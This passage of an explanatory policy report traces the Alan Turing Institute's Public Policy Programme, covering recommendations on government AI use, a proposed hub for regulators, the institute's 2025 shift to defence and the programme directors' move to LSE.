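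The fourth recommendation concerns staff who have started using AI without waiting for permission. In the research cited, about one in five professionals in the emergency services, schools, hospitals and social care already used generative AI, but only 32% of respondents felt they had clear guidance on it. CDDO had already published a framework for generative AI, so the recommendation was for the digital centre to bring it to workplaces, particularly councils. A year later, Dorobantu and Margetts still described professionals as using AI in a disorganised way "without clear guidelines".

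The problem may be the kind of guidance as much as its reach. David Fearne of the IT company Cognizant told APPG AI that the government's ethics framework for automated decisions lacked detailed, practical advice. The Open Data Institute told MPs that plans to support councils were also short on detail and risked creating a two-tier digital public sector. In Dorobantu's 2019 example, a council IT administrator had to judge whether to build an algorithm about children.

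Lastly, the authors want independent research partners who can give government neutral advice. They suggest a government innovation fund, new funding models for work with universities, and matching research council calls to the questions that departments publish. Government does commission such work, such as the Turing's study of productivity at the Department for Transport, but the authors describe a standing arrangement rather than individual commissions. Their recommendation may still be right, but they worked at a research institute that would have been an obvious candidate for the money, which is a reason to want support for it from someone else.

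### What the AI Exemplars found

The government has since tested some of this thinking. Its AI Exemplars programme backed a portfolio of AI projects across departments, and GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (June 2026) reviewed the first ten months. Departments were able to find good uses for AI and pilot them. Tools in the probation service had summarised more than 150,000 meetings, and an NHS fund for AI diagnostics had supported millions of scans. These figures don't show how much time probation officers saved or whether patients did better.

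Getting beyond pilots was slow and took a lot of resources. Teams struggled to show value early, ran into procurement rules and found their data wasn't ready. Departments also kept doing similar work in parallel. Dorobantu had warned about this in January 2025, giving the example of every agency building its own tool to summarise consultations. GDS concluded that the centre is most useful when it removes a shared barrier once for everybody.

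This supports the case for a digital centre, and the data problems are to be expected in departments with legacy systems. It gives less support to the claim that a shortage of in-house skills is the main obstacle, because GDS doesn't list skills among the barriers. However, an organisation reviewing its own programme may be slow to name a lack of skills as a barrier, and a team with more expertise might have handled both the data and the procurement better.

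GDS is moving to a smaller number of large, "transformational" projects in partnership with departments, such as a national AI tutoring programme. That fits the authors' wish for the centre and the departments to work together, but fits less well with Dorobantu's advice to get officials interested in photo checks. A large programme can consist of many small, well-tested steps, but she had noticed that small steps don't make the front pages, and ministers tend to be drawn to projects with an ambitious overall goal.

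### Is it better to build or to buy?

Margetts and colleagues accept that the private sector will always have a role but call in-house expertise "a must". Neither the short version of their article nor the blog post gives a cost for it. The suppliers who gave evidence alongside Dorobantu all had a commercial interest in government buying, and they argued for it.

Rachel Astall of Beam, a social enterprise, made the best case. Beam sells Magic Notes, which records social workers' conversations and drafts reports for them to check. Astall told APPG AI that social workers spend more than three days a week on paperwork, and that evaluations by councils and a University of Warwick team found Magic Notes saved each of them over eight hours a week. Beam also employs almost 100 caseworkers, so its engineers can learn from people who do the job, which a team in Whitehall would struggle to match. Astall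 had worked with councils where social workers still carried old Nokia phones, and said a centralised software update would never get AI adopted there.

Her figure for the national benefit needs more care. She valued the time saved by 100,000 workers at over £40 million a week, or £50 an hour. Over a working year of 1,693 hours, that comes to a salary of about £85,000. Overheads might account for some of this, but a council that budgeted on the figure would probably save less than it expected, and it would need someone on its own staff to spot the problem.

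Jon Atkin, who runs the small AI company Favom, complained that public bodies choose familiar platforms and well-known brands over better products, and that complex procurement shuts small firms out. Atkin wanted easier procurement, and a sister company of Favom's runs a procurement framework for small firms. But simpler rules wouldn't be enough by themselves, because buyers who can't judge a product will keep choosing a name they know, which nobody will blame them for. The complaint therefore also supports building in-house expertise, which would benefit small suppliers too.

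Morgan Rees of Capgemini, a consultancy that does this kind of work for government, said that departments should understand what to procure as a service and what to build themselves. That is sensible, but a department that relies on a consultancy to tell it the difference has already handed over the most important decision. The authors are right on this point, even if government builds very little, because it needs enough skilled people to choose a supplier, check the supplier's claims and leave the contract if the product fails.

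In-house expertise would do less to reduce the other dependence the authors describe, which is on Silicon Valley. A department can hire engineers to replace a systems integrator, but those engineers will still mostly build on language models rented from a few large companies. The authors hope that i.AI and the AI Security Institute can help government deal with those companies on better terms, which is a more modest and realistic aim than independence.

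## What role does she see for the Alan Turing Institute among UK AI bodies?

Dorobantu and her colleagues wanted the Turing to be a research body outside government that helps departments and regulators use AI and advises on how to govern it. They described this role in most detail for regulators, in a report she wrote with five colleagues.

### A shared hub for regulators

By 2022 the UK had chosen not to regulate AI technology directly. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, an account of British AI regulation, the government told existing regulators to take a light touch and govern AI at the point of use. The Office for AI, then a government unit, commissioned the Public Policy Programme to find out how regulators could do this. The resulting report, *Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022), bases its answer on interviews with staff at regulators of different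 sizes. Dorobantu is the last of its six authors, and the report doesn't show which parts are hers.

The team also set out to survey every UK regulator's readiness for AI, but found that no single list of regulators existed. According to *Are regulators fit for AI*, a summary of the report by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the team made its own list, which ranged from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council.

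Regulators had to oversee other people's AI, and they could also use AI in their own work, as the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) already did to spot possible breaches of consumer law online. Aitken and colleagues thought any plan to prepare regulators should cover both. One reason, in Gilbert + Tobin's reading, is credibility, since a regulator that can't use AI will struggle to tell others how to.

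The interviews showed gaps among individual staff, within organisations and across the regulatory system. Organisational gaps came up most often. Regulators lacked "absorptive capacity", the report's term for the ability to take in new knowledge about AI and use it, and they mostly blamed a lack of strong senior leadership. They were also short of money and specialists, and coordinated poorly. One interviewee complained that people were talking about the same thing in different ways.

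The proposed remedy was an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub. The Alan Turing Institute's summary of the report lists eight functions for the hub. It would bring regulators together on particular AI problems, track how the firms they regulate use AI, map risks and gaps in the rules, and suggest solutions. It would also build shared tools, train staff, pool people and equipment, and give industry and civil society a way to reach regulators. Joining would be voluntary, and government would have to help fund it. PEReN, a French centre that supplies data science to the regulators of digital platforms, served as an example.

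None of the regulators wanted a single AI regulator. They also didn't want a coordinating unit inside government, because it might threaten their independence, and thought their existing forums were too limited. They preferred a research organisation, and considered academic institutions a "safe space" for open discussion. The report concluded that the host should be a politically independent, established centre of excellence in AI with access to researchers from many disciplines.

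This nearly describes the Turing, whose own staff had done the interviews. The objection to a government unit is good whoever reports it. But officials may well have been polite about research institutes when talking to staff from one, so someone else should have tested the choice of host.

Gilbert + Tobin criticised the proposal for a different reason, calling it "modestly incremental" given how serious the report made the problem sound. The firm preferred an Australian plan that formally involved the cabinet, because some questions about AI are political and beyond any regulator's remit. That's true, but a hub that trains regulators wouldn't stop the cabinet from deciding those questions.

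The hub doesn't seem to have been set up as proposed. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to prepare and upskill regulators, according to UKTIN's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. Margetts told Pearson that the UK has nearly 100 regulators, so an equal split would give each about £100,000, enough for perhaps one experienced specialist for a year. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of regulators, later piloted a similarly named AI and Digital Hub. Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF AI Digital Hub pilot report* (2025) describes it as a free service that advised innovators on the rules, so it had a different purpose from giving small regulators the expertise they lacked.

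### How the role differed from other AI bodies

The Government Digital Service and its Incubator for AI build and run technology for government. The AI Security Institute focuses on the dangers of AI. In a 2025 letter to Parliament about the institute's work, Kyle, then technology secretary, described risks from people who misuse AI models and possibly "from the models themselves".

The Public Policy Programme mostly worked on more ordinary questions about how a particular public body should use AI or respond to it. The Alan Turing Institute lists a survey in which 29% of doctors had used some form of AI in their work, and a study with the media regulator Ofcom that found seven in ten Premier League footballers faced abuse on Twitter. It also lists a January 2020 ethics review that recommended caution about machine learning in children's social care. Dorobantu had raised the same worry in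 *Civil Service World* three months earlier.

The other difference was independence. Ministers direct the AI Security Institute, and its new vice-chair also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These ties should help the institute's advice reach the prime minister, but they also make it the sort of body that regulators had told Dorobantu's team they didn't want as a host.

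In practice, the Turing's boundaries with other bodies were unclear. An independent panel wrote the *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) for EPSRC, the research council that provides the Turing's core public funding. The review found no agreement on how the Turing related to DSIT or to the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

### What the 2024 review said about policy work

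The panel liked a lot of the policy work. It called the Turing's guidance for policymakers on using AI "a significant achievement" and thought placing staff inside departments was very valuable. Some departments trusted the Turing's advice, but others said the Turing couldn't always respond in the way they needed, or fast enough. The panel also worried that the Turing had no single process for checking the quality of advice that went out under its name.

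The panel was more cautious about the role Dorobantu and her colleagues had in mind. It wouldn't name the Turing as the government's independent adviser on AI, and had heard differing views on whether any one body could advise on everything. It said the role would need a mandate from higher up, a different staffing model and "significant additional funds", none of which ministers appear to have provided.

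The Turing's strategy was already moving away from the programme more than two years before a minister intervened. "Turing 2.0", published in March 2023, organised research around defence and national security, the environment, and health. Public policy could serve all three but was not one of them, which left the programme vulnerable.

The panel's most important condition for further core funding was a new governance structure. Every board member had a veto, and the founding universities kept control although they no longer provided core funding. The Turing replied that it had already rewritten its constitutional documents. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) then agreed a package of £100 million over five years, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*. That averages £20 million a year, and the panel had recommended at least £15 million.

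### The turn to defence

In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the Turing's chair, Douglas Gurr, asking the institute to "prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", as the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* (2025) reported. He wrote that work outside defence "would need to be reoriented to support this renewed focus", according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. On 15 August Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, agreed to "step up" defence work. They promised to continue work on the environment and health where this helped the government's missions and interested private funders, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025), but did not list public policy among the areas that would continue.

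Margetts stopped directing the programme in June, the month before Kyle's letter. Dorobantu had also left by 3 September, when a peer asked the government about "the recent departure of both co-directors", the programme's potential closure and its effect on the Turing's charitable mission (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

Lord Vallance answered on 19 September without mentioning the programme. He said that the Turing was consulting on how to concentrate on fewer projects and, as an independent organisation, was handling this internally. But a day earlier, in answer to another question also recorded by Parallel Parliament, he had said that "further steps are needed" towards a more focused model and that the government was working closely with UKRI and the Turing to deliver Kyle's vision.

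Staff alleged that, in a meeting after Innes announced her resignation on 4 September, the Turing's leaders said ministers were not interested in digital society and policy, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). If that is accurate, it is a better answer to the peer's question than the minister gave. By the time of that meeting, the Charity Commission had opened a compliance case after a whistleblowing complaint about governance and internal culture, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025).

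In October, Claridge (2025) described the resulting programme on defence, national security, health and the environment in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*. One new mission was to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattacks. The Turing closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that didn't fit, so not all of them were cancelled. Computer Weekly doesn't report how many belonged to the Public Policy Programme. The Turing's chief scientist, Mark Girolami, still spoke of putting AI "in the hands of our public servants", so helping government use AI remained at least a stated aim.

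### Where things stand in late 2026

UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, published around Easter 2026, praised the Turing's science but judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core" and the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny. UKRI asked for a plan by September.

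George Williamson, who used to run a government unit that builds gadgets for spy agencies, became the Turing's chief executive in May. In *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, Stan (2026) reports that Williamson thinks national resilience should now be the main focus. He believes Britain needs some AI it can use without anyone's permission, because political or commercial pressures could cut off its access to other systems. Stan adds that the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models for a time in June. The Turing can't match the big laboratories' budgets, but Williamson says it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. In October it began recruiting for this work, advertising for a *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*.

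Williamson's plan overlaps somewhat with Dorobantu's concerns. In 2024 she, Margetts and Bright warned about government's dependence on Silicon Valley, and hoped mainly for better terms from the companies. His plan would go further if the models are good enough that people want to use them. He also wants the Turing to spot state-backed disinformation, and the Public Policy Programme did several studies of misinformation and deepfakes.

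On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress". This is better than the verdict at Easter, but the Turing could be making progress and still not offer good value for money.

The programme's pages were still online in spring 2026, but the newest dated item among the impacts it reports was from February 2025, and the site's main research menu listed only defence, the environment, health and fundamental research. There is no known announcement that the programme has closed. But both directors have left and the new mission has no place for it, so it has probably ended as a distinct programme, even if some of its researchers remain.

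Dorobantu has made no known public statement about any of this. Margetts discussed her time at the Turing with Pearson but gave no reason for leaving. The order of events doesn't show why either of them left.

### Was the old Turing worth keeping?

Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine Works in Progress, argued in UnHerd (2025) that the Turing was rooted in universities that had long been absent from pioneering AI research, was slow to see the importance of large language models, and often got lost in politicised debates about ethics. He thought people who work in AI had more respect for its defence team, which hired non-academics and worked directly with the security services. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, argued that the institute had taken on too much and should replace its whole board, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up, says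 think tank* (2025).

Some of this criticism is convincing, because a national AI institute that was late to language models had missed the most important development in its field. But Chalmers was judging the whole institute, and the closest thing to independent evidence on its policy work is the 2024 review, which was mostly favourable. The 2026 value-for-money finding isn't conclusive either, because the institute had already lost both of the programme's directors when it was assessed. Some departments' complaints about slowness do apply to the policy work, and they matter because advice that arrives too late is of little use to government.

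Chalmers also thought the Turing would resist. He wrote on 14 August that ministers had no direct power over it and that its leaders had told staff they had no plans to change its focus. Those leaders published their agreement with Kyle the next day. DSIT later said the Turing relied heavily on public money, so it was fair for ministers to have "some kind of input". This is also a problem for the 2022 report, which called for a politically independent host for the hub. The Turing was independent in law but couldn't afford to refuse its main funder.

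Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, accepted that the Alan Turing Institute should do some defence work but called an almost exclusive focus on it "a perversion" of the institute's original mission. He told Times Higher Education that the country needs a body to give "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI. In comments published by the Science Media Centre on the news that the Turing's CEO was stepping down, Harin Sellahewa, a computing professor at the University of Buckingham, thought the Turing might no longer count as the national institute.

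Clement-Jones has the better argument about the gap, but that doesn't mean the Turing had to fill it. Government could have moved the policy work elsewhere and given it a separate budget and a duty to answer quickly. The reform's weakness is that ministers said what the Turing should stop doing but not who would advise a small regulator or a council instead.

### What LSE can take on

Ten days after Vallance's answer, Dorobantu and Margetts (2025) made the case for their next project in *Why AI needs social science*. They argue that social science should shape AI alongside computer science. They also think AI could transform social science as it has the natural sciences. This argument is broader than the one for the Turing programme, where the customer was usually a public body with a problem to solve.

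She returned to the theme at LSE's panel on 24 November. LSE described it as a discussion of how social science can shape AI innovation, which of AI's effects most need research, and how AI can change social science. LSE's site has a 93-minute recording, but there is no known transcript, and the event description includes no views attributed to her.

The planned Global Institute for Technology and Society has much the same aims. LSE says Margetts will lead the conversion of the Data Science Institute into the new body, which will do research to inform what AI can do, shape its effects, and support new discoveries in social science.

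A university can continue much of the old programme. It can study AI's effects on jobs and public services, build economic models for policymakers, write guidance and train officials. Regulators might also find it a better place to talk frankly, since they had named academic institutions as their safe space and LSE has no defence mission.

Other functions would be harder to move. The 2022 report called for a host with both technical and social expertise, and the Turing had a group of research software engineers whom the 2024 panel singled out for praise. The programme could also do some projects for free because the Turing paid for its team. LSE's announcement mentions neither a similar fund nor a standing service for British departments and regulators. The panel had objected that a handful of founding universities had too much control over a national institute, so other universities would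 probably object more strongly if a single university, LSE, claimed to speak for the field.
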